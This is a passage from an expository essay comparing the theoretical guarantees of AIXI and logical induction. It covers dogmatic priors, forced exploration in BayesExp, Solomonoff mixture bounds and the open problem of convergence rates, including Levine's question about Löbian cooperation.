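AIXI's defenders can reject such machines as unnatural. They could require that a machine and some standard reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This test excludes the indifference prior for an agent with a long lifetime, since the program would need about as many bits as the agent has steps to live. It works less well against dogmatic priors. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the reference machine with only 7 extra bits, and the reference machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a short program if the prescribed behaviour is simple. The test also leaves open which reference machine to use. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

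Another reply is to make AIXI explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a version of AIXI with added exploration. In every computable environment, the average gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in the limit, whichever universal machine it uses. But this guarantee also puts no bound on how long that takes, and Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard. An agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad, because the best possible value is then low too. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to greatly reduce its reward. Without added exploration, AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes.

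An agent built on a logical inductor has much the same problem. In Garrabrant's five-and-ten example, the trader that starts with most of the wealth affects the agent the way a dogmatic prior affects AIXI, and the usual remedy is again forced exploration. The objection about depending on an arbitrary starting point therefore applies to both kinds of agent.

Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA's runtime "abysmal" and acknowledge that its convergence bounds are uncomputable. They argue that an ideal can still help people understand practical methods, as Bayesian inference does for some machine-learning algorithms that only approximate it. They also propose an experiment that would choose a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, then search for roughly stable prices with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In 2016 they wrote that it remained to be tested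 whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. A success would support their hope that the theory leads to useful methods, but it would not supply the missing convergence rate.

### A theorem that would change the argument

The Solomonoff approach already has a computable guarantee for a limited class of predictors. An equal-weight mixture of a million predictors, each with a fixed time limit, has a total squared error below 7 if one of them describes the source correctly, since a million is about $2^{20}$ and each bit allows an error of 0.35. The mixture takes about a million times as long to run as a single predictor, but both its running time and the bound on its error are known in advance.

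A comparable theorem for logical induction would start with a finite list of traders and a sequence of sentences whose proofs arrive by known dates. It would state how long each day's prices take to compute and the maximum number of days on which a price could be off by more than 5 cents in a way one of the traders could detect. The restriction to known dates is needed because no computable deadline can cover all theorems. If the number of such days grew only in proportion to the length of a trader's program, logical induction would have something close to Solomonoff's bound for a computable reasoner. A proof that every such market needs an astronomical number of days or computing steps to become accurate would support the critics.

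Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses a similar problem about Löb's theorem. Levine considers a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma when it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they search through long enough proofs, but how long is an open question. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Logical induction needs the same kind of result, and Levine's survey, from September 2026, still describes logical induction only by its criterion.

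A bound on prediction error would not be enough for AIXI, because the dogmatic AIXI predicts its own percepts well. AIXI's defenders would need a principled restriction on universal machines and a proof that, under any permitted machine, the agent loses only a limited amount of reward compared with the best policy. The proof would also have to deal with environments in which a single mistake is irreversible. Leike and Hutter end by asking a more basic question, which is what a good standard of optimality for such an agent would be.
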